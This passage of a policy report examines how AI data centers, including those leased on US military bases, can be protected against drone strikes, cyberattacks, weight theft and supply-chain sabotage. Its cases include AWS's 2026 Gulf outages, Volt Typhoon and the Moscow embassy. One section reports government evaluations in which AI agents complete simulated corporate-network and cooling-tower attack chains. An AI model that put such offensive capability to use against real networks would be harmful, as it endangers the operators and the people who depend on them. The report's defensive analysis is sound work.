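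AWS's repair estimates grew quickly. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a timestamped copy of AWS's notices for Bahrain, first reports higher error rates early on March 2. About three hours later, AWS expected recovery to take "many hours," and by that afternoon it expected at least a day. By April 30, the estimate was several months. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that on September 15, AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one part of its UAE operation.

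In September, more than six months into the outage, more than 130 computing services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored only five in each country, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Damaged pumps and breakers might take weeks to replace in peacetime, but in the Gulf, fire and water had spread the damage, and crews had to work in a country still under attack.

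| Location | What happened | Condition in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, two groups of data centers | A direct drone hit on each, March 1–2 | Data lost in one, repairs continuing in the other |
| UAE, a third group | Still running in early March | Also listed as affected, repairs continuing |
| Bahrain, first group | Damage from a drone that landed nearby, early March | Data lost |
| Bahrain, second group | Disruption in April | Data lost, whole Bahrain operation offline |
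| Oracle building, Dubai | Debris from an interception hit the facade, reported April 4 | Minor damage when reported |

These events are good evidence of what one or two drones can do to a data center, but weaker evidence about deterrence. Iran attacked despite the UAE's strong and well-known defenses, but it was already under bombardment and had less to lose than a rival considering a peacetime attack on the United States.

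The Gulf strikes also show a risk of building near the military. Markovic notes that Iran's targets included Gulf states that host American bases. A near miss damaged a data center in Bahrain, and a missile aimed at a runway could do the same to a data center beside it.

### Conflicting accounts of Bahrain and Oracle

Amazon has never said that a weapon directly hit its building in Bahrain. After the near miss in early March, Reuters reported another disruption linked to drone activity around March 24. AWS's public dashboard did not list it as a new event, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). In an undated statement, Amazon blamed the conflict for the disruption in Bahrain but did not describe the damage.

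A more serious strike came on about April 1. Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were fighting a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that Amazon's operations had been damaged (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026), also citing the Financial Times, placed the strike at the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that manages AWS systems. These reports fit AWS's later statement that it lost a second part of its Bahrain operation in April, although AWS did not say where.

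Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in April that they had destroyed the Amazon facility, and on July 21 that they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported that nobody had independently verified the July claim, but *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) later reported the strike as fact. The Bahrain operation had been offline since April, so the July strike, if it happened, did not cause the outage.

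The Guards also said on April 2 that they had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's media office first called this "fake news," then confirmed that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the facade of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. The office described a minor incident with no injuries and did not call the building a data center, according to Business Standard's *Debris from aerial interception hits Oracle building in Dubai Internet City* (2026). Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, go further, describing an attack that damaged an Oracle data center. If Dubai's account is right, the air defense worked but debris still hit a building, which is a reason to intercept drones well before they reach a campus.

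### What an interceptor costs and what it saves

Outside estimates of the cost of a Shahed-type drone are usually between $20,000 and $50,000. The table uses $35,000 per drone and approximate interceptor prices from recent US military budgets and contracts.

| Interceptor | Approximate price | Price relative to the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided 70-millimeter rocket | $35,000 | 1 |
| Coyote interceptor | $125,000 | 4 |
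| Medium-range missile, as used by NASAMS | $1 million | 29 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $4 million | 114 |

A country that routinely fires Patriots at Shaheds will spend far more than its attacker. But this comparison leaves out the damage the interceptor prevents. Let m be the interceptor's price, s its chance of stopping the drone, and L the damage the drone would do on average if nobody shot at it. If interceptors are plentiful, firing is worthwhile when

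m < sL

With a $4 million Patriot missile and s at 0.9, firing makes sense if L is above about $4.4 million. If the drone has only a one in ten chance of hitting anything important, a hit would have to cost more than about $44 million on average to justify firing.

An AI campus easily reaches that level. Each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, including servers and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times, so $44 million is less than 0.1% of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus. If the campus has $40 billion of equipment that lasts five years, each idle day also wastes about $22 million of the equipment's useful life, more than the price of five Patriot interceptors.

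### When interceptors run short

The calculation changes if the defender cannot quickly replace what it fires. Suppose a battery has 32 Patriot interceptors and fires two at each target. An attacker sends 20 Shahed drones, which cost $700,000 in total. The battery fires at 16 of them, using all 32 interceptors, which cost $128 million, and has nothing left for the other four drones or for any missile that follows. A rival planning a larger war might consider the attack a success even if none of the drones hit anything.

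When interceptors are scarce, the real cost of firing one is the value of the best other use for it. Suppose a defender has only two interceptors left, which cost $8 million together, and an approaching drone would do $25 million of damage on average. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that a cruise missile will follow and do $1 billion of damage, and that the two interceptors would have a 90% chance of stopping it. Keeping them for the missile is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × $1 billion, or $180 million. Unless the defender has a gun or a cheaper interceptor, it should let the drone through, even though the two interceptors cost less than the damage the drone would do.

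A site therefore needs cheap defenses against drones even if it has Patriots. With many cheap interceptors, the crew would also not have to guess whether a missile is coming.

National stocks are also limited. Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors to all its customers in 2025, and agreed with the Pentagon in January 2026 to raise production to 2,000 a year over seven years. By September, Iran had sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles toward the UAE alone, according to Hindustan Times. Firing one Patriot interceptor at each would have used more than four years of production at the 2025 rate. The US Army has only about 15 Patriot battalions for commitments around the world, so a commercial data center is unlikely to get a permanent battery in peacetime.

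### What redundancy within one region protected

Cloud companies protect customers mainly by keeping duplicates, so that if one data center fails, others usually take over its work. AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones, which have separate buildings and power. A region's zones are within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can travel between them quickly.

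This design works well when failures are independent. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that at least two fail in the same month is about 0.03%. But a country at war with its neighbor can attack all three zones at once, and the same national air defense has to protect them all. In the UAE, drones badly impaired two of the three zones in about a day. Goel (2026) reported in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* that the third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two.

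In Bahrain, the first strike damaged one zone, and redundancy gave most customers time to move their work to other regions before the loss of a second zone in April took the region offline, according to the AWS notices in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. But when Kong, a software company, tried on March 2 to shift its service to the undamaged Bahrain zones, critical AWS services there were not responding, according to its log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

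Only customers with copies in another region could rebuild. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* warned its customers that they had no recovery options for data stored only in Bahrain. In Jain's (2026) *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield*, Renu Raman, the founder of a cloud company, said that backups in several facilities within one region still form a single target.

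Laws can also hinder distant backups. The UAE normally restricts domestic companies from moving data abroad, and it let some of them do so only after the strikes. The United States is large enough for a company to keep distant copies within the country, for example in Utah and Kentucky.

### Saving the work and spreading the chips

AI developers already save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training. A full checkpoint often takes about 14 bytes for each of the model's parameters, because it includes the training software's working values as well as the weights. A checkpoint of a model with one trillion parameters would therefore take up 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send to another state in about 19 minutes. If the developer sent a copy every hour and an attack destroyed the campus, it would lose an hour or two of training progress.

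A developer with a remote checkpoint would still need chips to continue training after an attack. Suppose an attack destroys a campus on day 60 of a 90-day training run. Without a remote checkpoint, the developer loses all 60 days of work. With one, it can finish in 30 days on another campus of the same size, or in about 60 days on a campus half as large. Checkpoints cost very little compared with a campus, but each remote copy is another place where a spy could steal the weights, so it needs strong protection of its own.

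Dispersal limits how much compute one attack can destroy. A developer with four 250-megawatt sites in different states loses a quarter of its capacity if a rival wrecks one, and the rival would need several attacks to destroy more. Google and Microsoft have already linked distant data centers for training, although moving data between them takes more planning and very fast connections. Dispersal also adds cost and complexity. Raman expects economies of scale to keep favoring large, centralized facilities.

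Spare capacity would let the developer keep working at full speed after losing a site. A fifth 250-megawatt site would cost at least $12.5 billion at current prices, which is a lot to spend on a backup alone. But the developer could use the site for less urgent experiments and interrupt them after an attack, so keeping this capacity in reserve would only mean delaying those experiments.

Physical hardening can reduce the damage from a hit. Blast walls between transformers and fire barriers between computer halls limit how far the damage spreads, and a strong outer roof can make a drone explode before it reaches the chips. UAE officials have raised the idea of building data centers underground and placing drone defenses near them. Burying the computer halls would help against drones and many missiles, but an attacker could still shut down the center by hitting equipment on the surface. A one-gigawatt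 data center produces about a gigawatt of heat, which chillers or cooling towers have to release outdoors, and its power lines have to come in from outside.

| Measure | Rough cost | What it protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | Over $1 billion with missiles, plus crew | Everything within its reach, until interceptors run out | Sites outside its reach |
| Remote checkpoints | Very low | Training progress | Chips, buildings and power |
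| Dispersal | Extra land, power and fast connections | Most of the compute after one attack | Each individual site |
| Spare 250-megawatt site | At least $12.5 billion, less if used for other work | Ability to continue at full speed | The damaged equipment |
| Blast walls and fire barriers | Low to moderate | Equipment next to the hit | Equipment in the open |

Remote checkpoints and blast walls are the better first purchases for protecting a data center against a limited attack on American soil. They are cheap, and the owner can install them without waiting for the Army.

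Dispersal conflicts with air defense, because one battery can guard a ten-gigawatt campus but not forty smaller sites across the country. The Portsmouth plan puts ten gigawatts in one place, or about $500 billion of compute at the price per gigawatt above. A battery would be easier to justify there than at any other proposed site, but a successful attack would also do more damage.

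## Military cyber protection for commercial data centers

Guards and interceptors can't stop an attacker who comes in through a data center's internet connection. The people who run the network have to do that, and a tenant on a military base would still run its own network. In the worked example, better cyber defenses cut a cyberattack's chance of success, p, from 25% to 15%. A base could contribute to that reduction only if military specialists had permission and time to work on the tenant's network and found intruders the company's own staff had missed.

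### Network boundaries on a base

A company's servers do not join the military's network just by being on Army land, just as a bank branch on a base keeps using the bank's network. The military's own computers on a base belong to the Department of Defense Information Network, a worldwide collection of systems that the Pentagon owns or runs. Military staff configure these computers, monitor traffic between the network and the public internet, and can disconnect suspicious machines. *10 U.S.C. § 2224* requires the defense secretary to run a program to protect the Pentagon's own information, systems and networks.

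The tenant's traffic would not normally pass the military's sensors either, because it would travel over fiber that the tenant rents from commercial carriers. The Energy Department told bidders at Idaho National Laboratory that it would not provide a fiber connection and that they had to find their own networking partners, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* (2025). The government and the tenant's customers both have reasons to prefer this separation. Without it, the government would carry the traffic of thousands of unknown customers, and the American military would inspect it.

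If the Pentagon rented part of a data center, military security rules and monitoring could cover the computers that ran military work, but not the rest of the campus.

### Who may work on a private network

Cyber Command runs the US military's cyber operations. Its four missions include defending the Pentagon's networks and American critical infrastructure against malicious cyber activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The infrastructure mission does not give the command a right to enter private networks. Much of what it does for private owners is to share intelligence and act against attackers on foreign networks.

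A subordinate headquarters, the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, directs the protection of the Pentagon's networks. Cyber protection teams of about 40 people search networks for intruders and help remove them. Cyber Command's original plan called for 68 teams to cover the whole US military, so they have little time for commercial landholders.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which shares a commander with Cyber Command, collects foreign intelligence and sets security rules for classified systems. It also offers defense contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious addresses. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the main civilian source of help for private infrastructure.

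| Organization | What it could do for a tenant | What it would normally need first |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command | Disrupt attackers abroad | Authority from the president or defense secretary |
| Cyber Defense Command | Coordinate military help | A request and Pentagon approval |
| Cyber protection team | Search the tenant's network for intruders | A request, Pentagon approval and the tenant's consent |
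| NSA | Share intelligence, filter malicious connections | The tenant's consent and, for many services, a defense contract |
| CISA | Scan for weaknesses, advise after an attack | The tenant's request or consent |
| FBI | Investigate, seize an attacker's servers | The tenant's consent or a court order |

American wiretap and computer-crime laws generally prohibit outsiders from monitoring or changing a private network without the owner's permission. A court order or a specific legal exception can replace that permission, but a land lease provides neither.

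If a tenant's staff found an intruder in the cooling controls, they would probably call the FBI and CISA, which might then ask the Pentagon for specialists. Pentagon policy text in the Cyber Policy Portal calls for the military to be ready to help on outside networks before, during and after an incident, but only "when requested and authorized." A senior official would have to approve the request, and the tenant would have to agree on what the team could copy and change. If the intruder planned to stop the pumps that afternoon, the tenant's staff would have to respond alone because military help would not arrive in time.

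In June 2026, the military was still deciding who would lead such a response. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command drafting plan to defend critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Colonel Adolph Rodriguez was designing a joint task force for critical infrastructure at the Cyber Defense Command. He said that local, state and federal agencies know who commands whom after a natural disaster or a terrorist attack, but not after a cyberattack. His proposal would borrow the arrangements that Northern Command uses to support civilian authorities. Rodriguez also wants "digital green zones," named after the guarded districts in Iraq and Afghanistan, to determine which systems most need protection. A large AI campus might qualify, but he did not mention one.

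A data center would have a stronger claim to help if the armed forces depended on it. The policy text in the Cyber Policy Portal counts private assets as defense critical infrastructure when they are essential to military operations. Notes to section 394 of Title 10 in the 2021 US Code also require regional and other major commands to stay informed about the cyber condition of bases and critical infrastructure under their control. A commander could cite these duties when asking a data center tenant about its network, but the tenant could still refuse a military team access.

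### What the leases promise and require

The public notices and legal accounts of the leasing programs contain no promise of protection by Cyber Command, a cyber protection team or the NSA. The cybersecurity terms they describe are duties of the tenant. The Army required a risk plan for its first four sites. Its November request requires developers to account for cybersecurity and accept limits on foreign participation and equipment sourcing, according to the National Law Review.

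The Air Force's terms for Alaska are similar. The tenant must follow national security provisions, and the government can terminate the lease, according to a summary of the Department of the Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2026). The Air Force plans to charge tenants per call for emergency services, but the summary describes no such arrangement for cyber incidents.

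Stricter rules would apply if the Pentagon became a customer. Doran and colleagues explain that federal contracts typically bring incident reporting, audit rights and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program that checks whether defense contractors protect government information. For most contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information, the program covers 110 security requirements. A company that falsely claimed to meet them could face penalties under the False Claims Act.

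Section 1513 of the December 2025 defense act also directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The framework must address insider threats, tampering and the corruption of training data, and include continuous monitoring and incident reporting, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). These are sensible standards for an AI data center, but contractors have to meet them with their own staff and money. The standards would not bind a tenant that served only commercial customers.

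The FY2026 defense authorization act's provision on data centers installed on military bases covers their energy and usage requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026) reported that a House proposal for the following year would bar leases to companies that install equipment with components made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

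It is unclear how many tenants would take on military work. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that the Army would receive a dedicated share of the computing power at Fort Bliss and Dugway in exchange for the leases. This would give the Army a direct interest in keeping those networks running. But the Army's November request does not commit it to buying anything, and the Air Force does not currently intend to use the Alaskan centers for its own work. If an Air Force unit later wanted capacity at a data center on a base, the Air Force would negotiate this separately from the lease.

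### Three systems to protect

A campus has at least three kinds of computer systems, and military help would be worth different amounts for each.

| System | What an attacker could do | Military monitoring | Threat intelligence | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | Stop or corrupt training, steal weights | Limited value without the developer's knowledge | Warnings about flaws in cluster software | Practical for training, hard when serving customers |
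| Office and cloud networks | Steal accounts that open the other systems | Useful for spotting known foreign methods | Warnings about stolen accounts and hostile addresses | Impractical for most daily work |
| Facility control systems | Cut power or cooling | Useful because normal traffic is repetitive | Warnings about equipment that attackers are studying | Practical if suppliers lose open remote access |

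Scheduling software divides a training job among thousands of GPUs. An intruder who controlled that software could cancel jobs, which the developer would notice at once, or introduce small errors into the calculations, causing the developer to waste weeks on a flawed model. To detect such errors, defenders need to know what a healthy training run looks like, and the developer's engineers know that much better than a visiting military team.

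Isolation protects a training cluster more than it protects a data center that answers customers' questions. Once a company has loaded its training data, the cluster needs only a few outside connections, which staff can watch closely. A center that serves customers has to accept internet traffic all day. The Air Force expects mainly commercial use of its sites, so many of the data centers there could not be cut off from the internet as the Army's preferred Top Secret campus could.

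Attackers usually get in through the office and cloud networks. An engineer might manage a cluster in Texas from a laptop in San Francisco, so an attacker who steals the engineer's login can start more than a thousand miles from the base. The NSA could tell the company which accounts and internet addresses a foreign intelligence service was using. Some of that information is classified, so the company would need staff with security clearances to receive it. Gekker and colleagues recommend that the government share classified threat intelligence with AI companies and adapt personnel vetting for people with access to sensitive AI systems. Both measures would work equally well for a company on private land.

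Facility control systems are often the oldest and least protected of the three. Many controllers execute any properly formatted command they receive without checking who sent it. Suppliers often keep remote access so they can service pumps or chillers without a site visit. If cooling stops in a hall of 100-kilowatt racks, temperatures can become dangerous within minutes. Servers normally slow down and then shut off before heat destroys them, so the likely result is an outage of hours rather than the loss of the chips.

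Commands can also damage machinery, as the Stuxnet malware did to Iranian centrifuges. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Protective relays can prevent such damage if an attacker cannot reprogram them too. Technicians who can run pumps and valves by hand also help by lowering B, the benefit of a successful attack.

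Military monitoring might help most with these controls. The control traffic to and from a chiller is much the same every day, so an unusual command stands out. The armed forces also run similar equipment at hundreds of bases and could warn a tenant about an intrusion they had seen elsewhere. But specialized security companies also sell such monitoring, and a tenant can hire one without the defense secretary's approval.

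Disrupting attackers abroad could protect all three systems. In 2018 Congress authorized Cyber Command to act in foreign networks against active campaigns by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. These operations don't require a data center's consent, and they protect private campuses as much as those on bases. The effect may not last. In 2020 Cyber Command reportedly interfered with Trickbot, a criminal network of hijacked computers, but its operators had much of it working again within weeks.

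### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by a RAND team led by Sella Nevo, proposed a scale for AI developers' security. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled professional working alone | $10,000 |
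| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services | $10 million |
| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

A rival government that wanted to delay an important American training run would be a level 4 or 5 attacker. Nevo's team judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5 security, and that doing so would probably take at least five years and help from national security agencies. They counted 38 ways to steal weights, including breaking into the building, exploiting software flaws, bribing employees and compromising suppliers.

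The scale measures protection against theft, so a high rating would not show that a data center could keep running under attack. Limiting outgoing traffic, a standard measure against theft, also slows the off-site backups that protect against sabotage. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy them in under three minutes. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, the copy would take about 18 days, which gives defenders time to notice. But sending the full 14-terabyte checkpoint to a backup site would then take more than four months. A developer that wants both protections needs a separate, encrypted line that leads only to its backup site.

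Later work has tried to spell out what level 5 would involve. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has drafted a standard that covers machines, networks, buildings, staff and supply chains. Gekker and colleagues' 2026 agenda contains several technical projects that would contribute:

- confidential computing, which protects weights and data inside the chips while they are in use
- tamper-resistant hardware modules to hold the weights
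- mathematical proofs that certain actions, such as copying the weights out, are impossible
- test standards modeled on the strongest attackers

Some of the researchers work for a company that sells such tests, although independent reviewers examined the agenda for bias.

A base could supply some of the items on this list, mainly a guarded building and perhaps cleared staff. But the developer and its suppliers would still have to redesign chips, software and working practices, and those designs would be the same whether the building stood on Dugway in Utah or on a private lot nearby. Some measures, such as shielding and separate cable routes, cost less if they are planned before construction. A company that leases land now and postpones its security design may have to rebuild later.

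### Volt Typhoon

Since 2023, American officials have found Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, inside the networks of utilities and other infrastructure. Microsoft disclosed the campaign in May 2023 and named Guam, home to major American air and naval bases, among the places affected. According to later press reports, the victims also included a water utility in Hawaii.

A February 2024 advisory by CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies described how the group works. It typically gets in through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device, steals an administrator's password, and then uses the network's own management tools. Because the group installs little malicious software, ordinary antivirus programs have little to detect. It had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

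The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to cause disruption as well as collecting information. They warned that it could manipulate heating, ventilation and air conditioning in server rooms and, in some cases, could reach surveillance cameras. A similar intruder in an AI campus's network could stop the cooling and watch the guards respond through the cameras.

In Littleton, Massachusetts, the group stayed inside the network of a public power and water utility for more than 300 days. The utility learned of the breach in late 2023 after the FBI called. It serves only a few thousand customers, but a utility of that size can supply a base or a data center. A tenant has no control over the utility's network, and the Cyber Defense Command has no standing authority over it.

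Breaking Defense reports that officials think the purpose is to slow or deter an American military response if China moves against Taiwan. If so, a data center that ran Army work or shared a power supply with a base would be a more attractive target for this group than one in an ordinary industrial park.

Military cyber power has not prevented the campaign. In December 2023, the FBI used a court order to remove the group's malware from hundreds of American home and office routers, but researchers found the group rebuilding its network the following year. The Congressional Research Service notes that Cyber Command's acting chief still listed China's persistent access to American infrastructure among his main concerns in his 2025 statement to senators.

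However, China is not publicly known to have used this access to cause a major outage. Fear of retaliation may be holding it back, or it may be saving the access for a war. Deterrence by punishment could therefore be working against sabotage even though denial has failed against intrusion. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva and linked them to American support for Taiwan. A state that wants its access to serve as a warning benefits from being identified, so a higher chance of attribution (q) does little to discourage it until it acts.

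### The 2025 SharePoint intrusion

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the American nuclear stockpile behind some of the strongest fences in the country. In July 2025, hackers got into some of its systems through SharePoint, a Microsoft program for sharing documents. The Energy Department, which oversees the NNSA, said the attack began affecting the department on July 18.

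The hackers exploited flaws in versions of SharePoint that organizations ran on their own servers. Microsoft had issued a fix earlier that month, but it was incomplete. Some attackers also stole cryptographic keys that could let them return after the owner installed a working fix. Researchers soon counted about 400 compromised systems worldwide. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China, two of them linked to the state, although it is not publicly known for certain which attacker breached each victim.

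The attack appears to have done little damage at the NNSA. The Energy Department said it affected very few of the department's systems, because they mostly used Microsoft's cloud version of the software, which did not have the flaws. No public report showed a loss of classified information. Classified networks are separate from the office systems that the hackers reached, and that separation probably did more to protect the agency's secrets than its guards did.

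A tenant at Savannah River, where the NNSA is arranging a data center lease, would probably use ordinary commercial office software, and the agency's physical security would not fix flaws in it. The tenant could copy what did work by updating software quickly and keeping the office network from reaching the cluster or the cooling controls.

### Cheaper attacks with AI

Intrusions like these have usually taken skilled people days or weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how much of that work models can do alone. Its main test is a simulated corporate network where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from gaining initial access to stealing protected data. The institute estimated that a human expert would need roughly 14 to 20 hours.

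*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 attack steps and the newest completed 9.8. The best single attempt reached step 22. Using ten times as much computing per attempt raised performance by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

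The results soon improved. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. In May a newer version did so in six of ten. The newer version also completed a second test, a simulated attack on the industrial controls of a cooling tower, in three of ten attempts. A few months earlier, facility controls had seemed partly safe from automated attacks, because no model in the earlier comparison had completed more than three of that test's seven steps.

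These simulations were easier to attack than a well-defended data center. They had no staff hunting for the intruder, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, the owner might respond to the first failed attempt by blocking the attacker's route in, which would make the other four much less likely to succeed.

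The worked example shows why cheaper attacks still matter. Against improved cyber defenses, the cyberattack had a p of 0.15, a cost C of 8 and a net value of −2. If AI halves C to 4, the net value rises to 2 and the attack becomes worthwhile. If AI also raises p to 0.2, the net value reaches 7, and the rival prefers the cyberattack to using an insider, which had a net value of 5. Leading cyber powers already employ large staffs, so the saving may mostly let them run more operations at once. It could also let a weaker state mount an attack that it previously couldn't.

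Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, and they have the advantage of being allowed to read the code and test every system. They also have to install the fixes. A company can update its office computers overnight, but it may have to wait months for a planned shutdown to update its chiller controllers.

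## Supply-chain and insider sabotage inside a defended site

A data center has to admit thousands of workers and truckloads of equipment, and the guards at its gate can check little more than whether they are expected. Supply-chain sabotage is tampering with equipment, software or construction before it enters service. An insider is someone who could use authorized access to a site or system to harm it. A tampered pump and a disloyal technician both enter with the owner's permission, so the sabotage's chance of success, p, depends mostly on checks made away from the gate.

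### From the factory to the computer hall

A 100-megawatt AI data center needs about 2,700 tons of copper, 150 to 200 tons of transformer steel and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*. A one-gigawatt campus would need roughly ten times as much, along with several hundred thousand chips.

Most of this equipment passes through many companies. An American company may design a chip, pay a Taiwanese factory to make it, and send it to Mexico for assembly into a server. The server maker then loads the firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. The checks at each stage can miss something.

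| Stage | Who handles the equipment | Usual checks | What the checks can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Makers of chips, transformers and pumps | Factory tests against the specification | Anything the specification does not mention |
| Assembly and firmware | Makers of servers and control systems | Digital signatures on the firmware | Malicious code from inside the company that signs it |
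| Shipping and storage | Freight companies and warehouses | Seals, serial numbers, delivery records | Tampering by a skilled intelligence service |
| Construction | Builders and suppliers of concrete or ready-made modules | Building inspections, tests before opening | Objects inside finished walls or sealed units |
| Maintenance | Vendors' technicians | Work orders, escorts, logs | Harm that resembles an ordinary repair |

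Factory and site tests mainly show whether a machine works. The buyer of a large transformer often sends an engineer to watch the maker test it, and repeats some of the electrical tests after delivery. A transformer with a part that will fail in a year could pass both sets of tests.

Digital signatures can protect a server's firmware from someone who alters it in a warehouse. The server checks the firmware against the maker's signature and refuses to start if the two do not match. But this check fails if an attacker inserts code before the maker signs it. In 2020, investigators found that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in signed updates from SolarWinds, an American software company. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The aim was espionage rather than sabotage, but the updates got past the customers' defenses because the customers trusted the supplier.

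An owner can examine every large transformer on a campus, because there may be only a few dozen, but it cannot take apart every server. Suppose a rival has tampered with ten servers and the owner closely examines a random 1% of its servers. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Ten bad servers among thousands would do little harm if spare machines could take over. Malicious firmware on every server would be much worse, but the owner can compare all the copies automatically.

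Intelligence services have tampered with equipment during manufacture and shipping. A 2010 NSA document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, described how the agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, added surveillance devices and sent the packages on to the buyers. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought for its members exploded in Lebanon and Syria because Israel had hidden explosives in them. The pagers carried a Taiwanese company's brand, so a ban on suppliers from hostile countries would not have kept them out.

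The evidence about transformers is thinner. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that federal officials had taken a Chinese-made transformer meant for a Colorado substation to Sandia National Laboratories for examination, but the government did not announce that Sandia had found any tampering. The Foreign Policy Research Institute is more concerned about an embargo, because China produces over 70% of the world's transformer steel. An embargo would lengthen the wait for a replacement, already two years or more, but it would not bring compromised equipment into the site.

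### The American embassy in Moscow

The best-documented case of compromise during construction is the new American embassy office block in Moscow, which Soviet workers began building in 1979 with Soviet materials. They hid listening devices in its concrete and steel, and added wrenches, pipes and loose electronic parts to confuse detectors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). The Americans halted the work in August 1985, when the building was 65% complete.

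The most serious mistake was letting Soviet contractors cast sections of concrete away from the Moscow site without American supervision, so that much of the structure arrived already finished. Another was having only 20 to 30 American naval construction personnel watch more than 800 Soviet workers. At the new Soviet embassy in Washington, by contrast, about 30 Soviet monitors watched about 100 American workers and accepted only concrete poured on site. The Americans in Moscow had perimeter sensors and cameras, but a series of "mishaps" soon disabled them.

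Removing the devices proved harder than keeping them out would have been. Many were in load-bearing parts, and an official said in a press clipping in the CIA's archive that tampering with them might weaken the whole structure. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported Representative Dan Mica's estimate that clearing the building and meeting security standards would cost about $90 million. By 1990 the State Department wanted to demolish and rebuild it for $270 million, which GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) warned could be too low.

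Contractors with Top Secret clearances removed the building's upper floors and built new ones, using materials that armed American guards escorted from Finland. The building finally opened in 2000, at a total cost of more than $370 million. The embassy put its sensitive work in the new floors and used the old ones for public business.

This was espionage, but a worker who can hide a microphone in a beam could also install a part meant to break. The Soviet government controlled the builders and their suppliers, an advantage a rival would lack in Texas or Utah. But data center developers increasingly buy power and cooling equipment as ready-made modules from distant factories. If the buyer never inspects the factory, those modules reach the site much as the concrete did in Moscow.

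### Supplier and ownership rules

The supplier rules for a leased data center depend heavily on whether the government is only the landlord or also a customer. In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14141 called for safeguards to improve the "cyber, supply-chain, and physical security" of laboratories that develop, store and use powerful AI, according to the text on GovInfo. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* notes that President Trump revoked it six months later in Executive Order 14318, which sped up the current land program.

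Some restrictions apply on both private and federal land. The Federal Communications Commission no longer approves new telecommunications and camera equipment from certain Chinese companies, including Huawei and Hikvision, so importers cannot sell new models in the United States. The Commerce Department can also block purchases of information technology from foreign adversaries, as it did in 2024 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

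The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American companies and some land deals near military sites. In May 2024, after a CFIUS review, President Biden ordered the Chinese-owned company MineOne to sell land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and to remove its equipment from the cryptocurrency-mining center it had been running there. CFIUS usually has no role if an American-owned developer buys foreign equipment.

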